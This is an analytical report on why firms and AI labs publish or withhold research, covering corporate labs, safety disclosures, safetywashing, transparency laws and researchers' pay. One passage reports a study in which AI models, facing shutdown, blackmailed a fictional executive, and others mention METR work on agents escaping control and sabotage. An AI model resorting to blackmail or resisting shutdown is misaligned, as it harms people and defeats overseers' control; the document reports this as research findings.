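Large American companies faced similar choices long before AI. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues argue that these companies began to invest in basic science in the 1920s and 1930s because their inventions increasingly depended on it and American universities lagged behind Europe's. Large companies with few competitors were especially likely to invest, since they could keep most of the benefits.

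AT&T's Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, fits this pattern. AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service until the government broke it up in 1984, so other companies could learn from Bell Labs' papers without taking many of AT&T's customers. Economists have also suggested that companies do scientific research and publish it to make better use of outside discoveries, motivate their scientists and impress investors, customers or regulators. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) reviews these explanations.

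Xerox had less protection from competitors. Discoveries from its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), one of the most inventive corporate laboratories of the 1970s, often ended up at companies such as Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. Xerox still recovered its investment for a time through inventions close to its main business, such as the laser printer.

Companies have since withdrawn from much of this research. To study why, Arora and colleagues collected about 800,000 scientific papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015. They treated a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the inventor had used the research. Companies tended to publish more if their own patents had cited their earlier papers, and less if competitors' patents had cited them. Research that competitors used also added less to a company's market value.

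A promising field can attract both papers and patents, which would hide some of the drop in publishing that occurs when rivals use a company's research. Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in research tax credits between US states, which affect how much rivals patent but not how promising the science is. They estimated that an extra citation from a rival's patent goes with about 0.2 fewer papers a year, and an extra citation from the company's own patents with about 0.3 more. For the two effects to cancel out, a company would have to use its own research about two-thirds as often as its rivals do.

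Rivals' use of corporate science grew faster than companies' own use over the period, which may help explain companies' withdrawal from science, though Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect. In the published version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) expect companies to devote a smaller share of their research and development to science as they become more sensitive to rivals' use of it.

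The 2020 draft also tests the idea that companies publish to attract researchers. If that were the main reason, citations from rivals should make a company more valuable, because they confirm the quality of its science. The study found that they made it less valuable, so any gain in reputation was too small to offset the help to competitors.

The comparison with AI labs has limits. The sample covers publicly listed manufacturers and ends seven years before ChatGPT's release. The study also measures research by counting papers, so a company that continued its research in secret would look the same as one that closed its laboratory. AI labs have greatly expanded their research, so outsiders have more reason to worry about secrecy than about closures.

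The pressure on AI labs may be stronger in one respect. Companies with at least one cited paper received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but 3.1 after Arora and colleagues weighted the citations by how closely the companies competed. Much of the outside use was therefore probably harmless to the company that published the paper. The leading AI labs sell similar products to the same customers, so outside use of their papers is more likely to hurt them.

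### Whether safety papers escape

Even if all this is true of capabilities research, it may not apply to safety. Many safety papers would do a lab little harm even if that harm rose tenfold, and the lab can often remove the sensitive parts of others. Hemmadi reports that the software company ServiceNow has become less likely to publish about technology it is building into products, and that when it does publish, it replaces its own datasets with public ones. A safety team could similarly demonstrate a problem on a small public model instead of the lab's best one.

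Secrecy about capabilities might increase safety publishing if safety becomes the only subject researchers can still publish on. In the earlier example, a lab with two safety researchers and eight people developing training methods saved only $100,000 by releasing a safety paper. If the lab bans papers on training but lets those eight spend some time on publishable safety work, the saving could approach $500,000. The lab would then have a reason to release safety papers it would previously have withheld. Researchers who own shares might approve if they think the papers reassure customers and regulators.

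This works only if capabilities researchers can do safety work and want to. A specialist in making chips run faster may have nothing to contribute to research on deception in language models, and would still be unable to publish in the field where they are known. Researchers could also present capabilities work as safety research to get it through review, which would increase the number of safety papers without adding much to what outsiders know about safety.

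If safety becomes the one subject researchers can still publish on, then when a lab tightens its publication rules, its training papers should decrease in number, while its safety papers should hold steady or increase and include more authors from its capabilities teams. The content of the safety papers could change even if their number doesn't. The lab might publish more tests of public models while withholding what it knows about how its own models fail.

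## Other explanations for releasing safety work and holding back capabilities work

A lab might share safety research and keep its training methods private even if it had no trouble hiring. Its leaders may believe that safety work helps everyone while capabilities work speeds up a dangerous race. They may want customers, regulators and the public to trust the company. Or a law may require the lab to publish certain safety information. Labs may still compete for researchers in all these cases, but hiring would be a secondary reason for what they publish.

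### Safety as a common good

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest statement of the principle. It sorts the company's research into three types: capabilities research; "alignment capabilities" research, which develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", which checks whether those methods work. Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish the capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

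The argument is that nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI systems behave well, and rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they can't trust. A published method for building stronger models therefore leaves everyone less time to solve the problem, while a published safety method can help whichever lab builds those models. Anthropic also had a reason to publish bad news. It wrote that if safety turns out to be practically unsolvable, its job will be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm, which would be hard to do in private.

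Anthropic seems to have given up revenue at least once because of this belief. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It offered Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and other available models had narrowed. This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns a product rather than a paper, but a company interested only in money would probably have released the model.

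In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, all of whom stand to gain from faster progress. Matuschak also asks why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. This matters because a safety paper is a common good only if other people use it. Dario Amodei's story of rivals setting up interpretability teams partly answers the question.

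A lab could keep training methods private for commercial reasons as easily as for safety, so alignment capabilities research is a better test of the principle. Anthropic says these techniques, which include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), are often "economically valuable", but it maintains that developing RLHF was safety research. It argues that later safety methods were built on RLHF, and that other developers may invest more in alignment if they see that it makes models more valuable. A lab that accepts this argument should publish such methods even when competitors will profit from them. But a method that makes models more useful may also speed up the race, so a lab that sincerely holds the principle could either publish the method or withhold it.

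OpenAI adopted a similar principle earlier, in its Charter. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, attached the Charter to congressional testimony on 18 April 2018 and described it as recently published (Clark, 2018). At the time, OpenAI was publishing most of its AI research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

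Two years earlier, Sutskever had made much the same forecast in his private email, also on grounds of safety. But he had defended openness until then as a way to recruit, and the Charter's passage on publishing doesn't mention recruitment. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Anyone who believes that has a principled reason to protect the company's lead, and will find it hard to distinguish that reason from a commercial one.

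OpenAI first applied the policy to GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. In February 2019 the company published a paper about the model but withheld the largest version, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use the model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released a small version immediately, bigger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had trained and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

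The decision fits the principle reasonably well, because OpenAI held back what it thought people could misuse and released it when the danger seemed small. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the decision did attract plenty. Holding the model back did little harm to hiring, since the researchers still got their paper. The copy shows that once a lab has described a method, keeping the finished model private may delay other people by only a few months.

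By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding the method as well. In its technical report on GPT-4, it gave no details of the model's size, design, training data or computing power, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI did not say how much each reason counted.

### Capability figures released for safety reasons

If labs hold back capabilities work because it is dangerous to share, they should release some of it when sharing would make the world safer. Several disclosures in the autumn of 2026 come close to testing this prediction.

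In September, Anthropic published three measurements from inside the company: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way to give the public and governments a better view of what labs are doing.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information from the results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate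 other AI developers".

METR had a different experience when it studied the danger of AI agents escaping their developers' control, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. So the labs left in most of the important information about misbehaviour, whereas Anthropic had cut most of the important information about the speed of research. Anthropic's stated reason doesn't show whether safety or commercial interest motivated those cuts, because helping other developers go faster would both intensify the race and hurt Anthropic's business.

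On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released pretraining figures of a kind that labs usually keep private. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better, and perplexity is another way of expressing the same thing. The figures cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on part of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

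Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that labs agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Labs need a common measure to agree on such limits, and one of them had to publish first.

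The release had a real downside for OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for accepting it and pointed out that the graph showed little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A company thinking only of its image might have left that out. But a loss curve reveals little about how the lab trained its models.

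Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, and on 4 December it did. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". He had reservations about using loss to set limits, partly because it doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. But he wanted shared measures that would help labs avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic's data went back to the first Claude and included three unreleased models. The newest, from November, was far ahead of Anthropic's best public model.

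Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's assessment contained Anthropic's perplexity scores, though he has no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic treated the scores as confidential when the assessment appeared in early November, then published them in early December. They can hardly have become less useful to competitors in that month, but OpenAI had released its own scores. On the principled reading, Anthropic published in response because limits work only if several labs take part. On the reputational reading, it didn't want to look less open than OpenAI when people were already comparing the two.

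A suspicious reader could also see a commercial motive in the choice of measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. A limit on perplexity per token that ignored this difference would therefore constrain Anthropic sooner. But Pachocki also proposed using other measurements, and a careful standard would correct for the difference.

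Hiring is a poor explanation for these releases. Researchers who improved the models get no individual credit from a loss curve, and neither Pachocki nor Kaplan gave recruitment as a reason.

### Reputation and safetywashing

Critics of the labs often see safety research as partly advertising. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuses Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety". In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf argues that the company has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

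*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looks for a way to measure the problem. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. If models score better on a safety test simply because they are more capable, a lab can train a bigger model, report the higher score and claim to have made AI safer.

To find out which tests have this flaw, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the one weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. Finally, they compared the models' ranking by that score with their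 ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
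| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four rows measure something very close to capability. Ren and colleagues also describe a lab misusing a test. Half of the bias test BBQ consists of questions whose answers are plainly stated, and its creators meant that half only as a check on reading ability. Google DeepMind reported it as a measure of safety, though its correlation with capability was 76.8%.

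These figures show that a lab wanting to look safe can choose from many tests on which its next model will probably improve anyway. If reputation drives publication, we would expect labs to favour tests like TruthfulQA and say less about sycophancy, where more capable models did worse. The figures don't show that most safety research is empty. A test that is misleading for comparing different models can still be useful for comparing two methods on the same model, as Ren and colleagues say of one common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). They also examined tests rather than labs' decisions about what to publish.

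In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare large technology companies to tobacco companies. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused cancer, American cigarette companies announced that they would pay for independent research into smoking and health. The money made the companies look responsible, won them allies in universities and supported a good deal of work on causes of disease other than smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that large technology companies similarly use their funding of academics to improve their image, influence universities, steer researchers' questions and find sympathetic experts.

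The comparison with tobacco companies is about grants to outside researchers, so it fits the labs' funding of outside work better than it fits papers by their own staff. Tobacco companies also spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI labs have warned publicly that theirs could cause a catastrophe. But a company can steer research without denying any danger, and Khlaaf's complaint about the focus on distant catastrophes is about this kind of steering.

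Medicine provides better numbers. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for by others. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

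The usual checks for poor methods, such as whether a trial assigned patients at random, did not explain the gap between sponsored and independent studies. Sponsors can get good results honestly by, for example, testing a drug against a weak alternative or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. AI labs have similar freedom to choose which models, tests and findings to write about, and they rarely announce a study before they know the results. But the review's estimate for harmful side effects, the finding that would matter most to AI safety, was so uncertain that sponsored studies could have been either more or less favourable than independent ones.

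The labs can reply that they publish results that make poor advertising. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. *Core views on AI safety* lists dishonesty, sycophancy and a stated desire for power among the faults that researchers had already found in AI systems.

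The paper is hard to dismiss as safetywashing, since it reported bad news and Anthropic's own model was among the worst. Still, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, so customers had little reason to switch. A company that sells itself on safety may even gain from publishing such a paper, because doing so makes the company look candid and makes people more worried about the problem it claims to take seriously.

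Bad news about one lab alone is a harder test, and Anthropic has exposed itself to some. In 2025 it gave METR unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, along with other private evidence, and METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a later, unfavourable review, METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report had relied partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's models, and the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, among other problems. A lab that cared only about appearances would not invite this kind of scrutiny, although one that cared about its long-term reputation with regulators might.

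Other labs have been less willing to hear bad news from their own staff. Google's managers, for example, asked for a more positive tone in the study of recommendation systems. A lab's concern for its reputation therefore encourages candour when outsiders would find the problem anyway or when honesty is part of what the company sells, and silence otherwise.

### What the law requires

Labs now publish some safety information because the law requires it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires the most from those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish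 a report summarising their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played.

The duty covers only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This excludes most bias, bad advice and flattery. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

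The computing threshold may also exclude important models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 凤凰网. The law could still cover such a model if the company used enough computing in later rounds of training, which also counts towards the total.

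In Europe, the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to comply with the Act's other duties for these models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. For the most powerful models, signatories write a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, and send these to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

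These documents resemble system cards more than research papers because they cover one company's products, whereas a paper's findings may apply to every lab's models. A lab could comply fully with SB 53 and the code without publishing any more safety research, such as a study of interpretability or a new technique for making models honest.

These laws also came too late to have started the pattern, since OpenAI announced its policy in 2018 and Anthropic in 2023. They do make it harder for a large developer to release a powerful model without a safety report, as Google did with the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But SB 53's public reporting rules apply when a model is released, so Anthropic went further than the law required when it published results for its three unreleased models.

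Labs may also publish safety work to influence future rules, since companies that propose a standard have some chance of getting one they can accept. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the perplexity figures to the accord, saying that the labs had agreed to develop safety standards and that he thought a discussion of perplexity could help.

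### Where the explanations disagree

Each of these explanations is consistent with a lab publishing flattering safety results and withholding dangerous details, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, so a lab that does both could have any of these motives.

Unflattering results are more useful for telling these explanations apart. A lab acting on principle should publish them promptly, because other developers need the warning. A lab protecting its reputation should hesitate, especially if the problem affects only its own models. Hiring gives a lab some reason to publish, since finding a striking failure can make a researcher well known, but publishing may also lose the lab customers. The law requires a summary if the risk is catastrophic and usually requires nothing otherwise.

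The explanations also differ on what a lab would do with commercially useful safety methods. A lab following the hiring rule would usually withhold them. A lab acting on principle would publish them and accept the commercial loss, unless they would also speed up the race. A lab concerned with its reputation can announce that its model has become safer and keep the method secret, since few customers would know how to use it.

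| Kind of work | Hiring | Principle | Reputation | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering safety results | Publish | Publish | Publish prominently | Summary for catastrophic risks |
| Unflattering safety results | Publish if staff want it and few customers would leave | Publish promptly as a warning | Delay or soften, unless candour earns trust | Summary for catastrophic risks, with redactions |
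| Commercially useful safety methods | Withhold if rivals would gain more than the lab saves | Share despite the loss, unless the method speeds up the race | Announce the benefit, keep the method | No duty to publish |
| Dangerous details | Usually withhold, as misuse would hurt the lab | Withhold | Withhold | Redaction allowed |

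## How much researchers will give up in order to publish

The simple rule for publication depends on *d*, the fraction of pay that researchers would give up to publish. The worked examples assumed 5%. Economists have tried to measure *d* among biologists and other young scientists, and two studies from 2026 show how publishing affects AI researchers' careers.

### Several job offers to the same biologist

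Comparing salaries at companies that let scientists publish with salaries at companies that don't can understate how much scientists will give up to publish, because the two groups of companies employ different people. The best scientists gain most from publishing, because a few of them get most of the credit for discoveries, so they look for employers that allow it. A company that allows publishing may therefore pay the same salaries as one that doesn't, even though its scientists would want more money to work at the other.

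*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) avoided this problem by comparing offers that the same person received during one job search. If a biologist has one offer that allows publishing and another that forbids it, differences in ability can't explain the gap in salary. Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates in 1998 and 1999, most of whom were finishing postdocs (temporary research posts) and looking for permanent jobs. Economists had previously studied people who changed jobs, but those people may have suited their old jobs badly or gained valuable new skills, and either could affect their pay.

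The survey found 66 biologists with more than one research offer. They had 166 offers in total, 123 of them with usable salary data, and the average salary was a little over $60,000. When Stern compared offers across different people, those that allowed publishing paid about 3% more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But they paid about 24% less than other offers to the same person, or about $14,000 less on an average offer (the estimate was −0.27 on the natural logarithm of salary).

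The evidence for this figure is thin. More than 90% of the 123 offers allowed publishing, so at most a dozen or so forbade it, and a few unusual jobs could have changed the result considerably. The discount remained when Stern controlled for stock options, promotion prospects and the type of employer, but it shrank and became only marginally significant when he excluded university jobs.

Stern published a revised version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* in 2004. Its main estimate was −0.19, or a discount of about 20%, based on 164 offers to 164 biologists, according to lecture notes by the economist Williams (2015), *Scientific workforce*. The revised paper's summary still includes the caveat that the finding depends on comparing offers to the same person. Sanders and Schneier also cite a discount of roughly 20% for industry jobs.

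Biologists may have accepted some of the pay discount in exchange for freedoms other than publishing. Jobs that encouraged publishing also tended to let them continue their earlier research, and Stern could not fully separate the effects. Of 53 biologists who ranked their offers, only 16 ranked the best-paid job first for freedom to choose projects. An AI lab could offer that freedom without publishing anything.

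### The preference and productivity effects

Stern distinguished two reasons why a company might let its scientists publish. The preference effect is that scientists enjoy taking part in open science and will accept less pay to do so. The productivity effect is that the company's research improves, because scientists who take part hear about discoveries earlier and are better at judging them. If scientists can bargain for a share of the resulting gains, the productivity effect raises their pay, which counteracts the preference effect.

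In Stern's model, the difference in pay between an open and a closed company is

*a* × (*s* × *g* − *v*),

where *a* is the scientist's ability, *g* is the company's gain in productivity, *s* is the share of the gain that goes to the scientist, and *v* is the value the scientist places on open science. Both *g* and *v* are multiplied by ability because better scientists get more out of taking part, and so do their employers.

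Suppose *a* is 1, *g* is $40,000, *s* is a quarter and *v* is $30,000. The scientist receives $10,000 of the gain but accepts $30,000 less for the chance to publish, so the open company pays $20,000 less. An economist who saw only the salaries would underestimate how much the scientist values publishing. The company saves $20,000 in pay and also keeps research worth an extra $40,000, minus the cost of things like conferences and staff to approve papers.

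The simple rule for AI labs left out the productivity effect, so it may understate their reasons to publish, though it is hard to know by how much. A lab's researchers can read rivals' preprints without publishing anything, but they may learn less from outsiders if they can't discuss their own work in return.

Stern's estimate also doesn't show why the biologists valued publishing. Williams notes that they may have wanted a public record to help them find their next job. This is consistent with Stern's own explanation, quoted by MIT News, that an employer who stops a researcher from publishing and "letting everybody know you're a good scientist" will have to pay a "tremendous wage premium".

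### What young scientists say they would accept

The amount of pay that researchers would give up to publish varies widely around the average. Sauermann and Roach surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs for *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014). Some would refuse almost any amount of money to give up publishing. But among those most likely to seek research jobs in industry, more than a third would give it up without extra pay.

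*The Price of Silence*, by Sauermann and Roach, measures how much extra pay young life scientists would want in return for limits on publishing. It surveyed 1,400 of them, asking for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed only in how much they allowed scientists to publish. If someone would take $80,000 from a company that allows publishing and $90,000 from one that restricts it, that person's price for accepting the restriction is $10,000.

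This method captures people whom Stern's could miss, including those who don't care about publishing at all. But the jobs were imaginary, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would when considering a real offer. Stern used real offers, but they show what employers were willing to pay, which may be more than the biologist would have accepted.

In an earlier paper with the same title, Sauermann and Roach (2011) reported that the life scientists who wanted careers in industry cared particularly little about publishing. Some seemed to regard it as a burden. A company that wants papers from such people may have to pay them extra.

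In the 2014 study, scientists who rated their own ability higher asked for more money to give up publishing, as did those who had trained at leading institutions. Both groups also expected higher salaries whether or not they could publish. A company that lets them publish therefore has to pay them more than other scientists, and a company that doesn't has to pay them even more. Sauermann and Roach conclude that a company can keep its research secret at little cost by hiring people who don't mind giving up publishing, but may end up with a weaker workforce.

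### How sorting affects the pay gap

People who care little about publishing can take jobs at closed companies, leaving jobs at open ones to those who care a lot. Economists call this sorting. *Career Choices and Earnings Trajectories of Scientists* (Agarwal and Ohyama, 2012) models such a labour market, where scientists differ in both ability and taste for science.

Because of sorting, the pay gap between open and closed companies can be very different from the average price of publishing. Suppose there are 100 equally able researchers. Thirty-five would give up publishing for nothing, 30 would want $10,000 a year, 25 would want $30,000 and ten would want $100,000. The average price is $20,500. But closed companies only have to pay enough to attract the last person they need:

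| Researchers the closed companies need | Extra pay they must offer |
|---|---|
| 30 | $0 |
| 60 | $10,000 |
| 80 | $30,000 |
| 95 | $100,000 |

If only 30 of the jobs bar publishing, an economist would find no pay gap between those jobs and the rest, and might wrongly conclude that nobody cares about publishing. If 95 bar it, the pay gap is nearly five times the average amount researchers would give up to publish.

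This makes Stern's result somewhat surprising. Since more than 90% of the job offers he studied allowed publishing, the few closed employers should have been able to find biologists who didn't mind. Perhaps they wanted particular people and couldn't tell who cared about publishing. Many of Stern's biologists also came from leading research institutions, where, according to the later surveys, people valued publishing more. Or the closed jobs may have paid well for some other reason.

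When researchers differ in how much they value publication, an AI lab also gains more by allowing it if its rivals forbid it. When every researcher valued publication at $50,000, an open lab gained the same advantage whatever its rivals did. In the example above, if all the other labs forbid publication, the first to allow it could hire the ten researchers keenest to publish for up to $100,000 a year less than its rivals pay. If 70 of the 100 jobs already allow publication, it saves nothing. So the gain from allowing publication should grow as more labs become secretive.

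### Applying the price to an AI lab

A percentage estimated from biologists earning $60,000 a year may not hold for AI researchers earning $1 million. Stern acknowledged that biologists with doctorates may be an extreme case, with an unusually strong taste for science. It is also unclear whether the amount researchers will give up to publish rises in proportion to their pay.

If researchers would give up 20% of their salary to publish, a lab with ten researchers on $1 million each saves $2 million a year by letting them. That is four times the saving in the original example, and just enough to break even on publishing the safety technique that also improved the product. If researchers instead value publishing at a fixed sum, Stern's $14,000 is roughly $28,000 in today's money, and the lab saves only $280,000. It would still publish the ordinary safety paper, which has a leakage cost of $100,000,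 but would keep the technique secret. We can't tell from the wage studies which calculation is closer to the truth.

A company may also care less about the salary discount as its research becomes more valuable. Williams describes a model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, who took Stern's finding as evidence that scientists must be paid extra to give up control over their work. They imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if it passes ten stages of research. If each stage has an even chance of success, the project is worth about $10 million at the start and $5 billion before the last stage, ignoring research costs. Saving on salaries matters at the start, so it makes sense to let scientists follow their own interests, as universities do. By the end, the company cares much more about directing them towards the product. The model is about who chooses the projects, but the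 same reasoning could apply to who decides whether to publish.

### What an accepted paper does for an AI researcher's career

Direct evidence on AI researchers is more about their careers than about what they would give up to publish. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, tested whether publishing a paper helps people get jobs at six "top firms": Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. People who publish may be more capable or more interested in working in industry than those who don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading.

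One study used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes rejected papers public along with accepted ones. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10. The conference accepted over 80% of papers that averaged more than 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5, but decisions on papers in between were hard to predict. At a similar conference in 2014, a second set of decision-makers rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

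Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones, until the two groups matched on average in education, earlier jobs, past publications and several other respects, including two measures of reviewers' scores. They left out authors who already worked at one of the six firms. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of these firms by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

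Students and postdocs benefited most, with a rise of 9.4 points after three years. The gain went mainly to men, while women in this group became more likely to get tenure-track jobs, which can lead to permanent university posts.

The comparison is imperfect because, even after the weighting, accepted papers scored slightly higher on average than rejected ones, by 0.38 points, and the people making the final decisions may have noticed merits that the scores missed. But the rise is too large and too consistent across methods to dismiss easily.

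Recruiters could read the rejected papers too, so acceptance must have helped in some way other than making the work public. It may have served as a mark of quality, or given authors a chance to meet employers. Companies paid $5,000 to $100,000 to sponsor the conference, and Google, Amazon and Facebook did so every year from 2017 to 2025. A lab that lets its staff publish only on the company's website may therefore help their careers less than one that lets them submit to conferences.

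### What happens to their papers after they move

The firms recruit researchers because of their papers, but the researchers publish less after they join. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who moved to the six firms with researchers who took tenure-track jobs. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. It compared academics who left for industry with academics who moved between universities, because people who change jobs may differ from those who stay.

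| | Miserocchi and colleagues | Akcigit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Six large technology firms | Any employer outside higher education |
| Time after the move | Five years | Three years |
| Papers a year, relative to the comparison group | 57% fewer | 65% fewer |
| AI papers a year | 46% fewer | Not separated |
| Patents a year | Not studied | 530% more |
| Earnings | Not studied | 63% higher |

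Output falls by more than half in both studies, which use different data. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year because researchers choose the six firms over universities. They warn that this estimate may be too high if researchers write extra papers beforehand to attract recruiters, since some of the fall would then be a return to their normal output.

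The papers that do appear are often influential. After moving to the six firms, researchers became more likely than those on the tenure track to produce AI work that ranked in the most cited 10%. Better computers and data could explain this, as could a review process that approves only the best results.

Money is an obvious reason to accept such a change. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in academia, both in 2015 dollars. The gap of about $1.5 million was roughly five times as large as in 2001, and it excludes unexercised stock options. The best-known offers since 2021 have been far higher.

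These figures reflect more than the value researchers place on publishing. People who leave a university also give up teaching, students and perhaps tenure, and may gain access to far more computing power. Their skills are also worth more to a company that can sell the results, so companies might have to pay more than universities even if they all allowed unlimited publication. The studies also don't show how many of the missing papers were blocked by an employer. Some researchers may have been glad to stop writing papers and build products instead.

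The rise in patents suggests that some of the researchers' work appeared in patents instead of papers. A patent is public and names its inventors, so it can bring some of the recognition that a paper would. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach speculate that patents might satisfy scientists who want recognition from their peers, but probably not those who publish to advance science. A company could use patents to satisfy the scientists who want recognition while still controlling how others use the work.

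### Publishing to get hired and publishing once hired

A lab can value applicants' papers highly and still forbid its employees to publish. Universities pay for most of the work that students publish, and labs can use those papers to decide whom to hire without revealing their own research. Competition for researchers may therefore produce many papers by people hoping to join the labs and few by the labs' employees.

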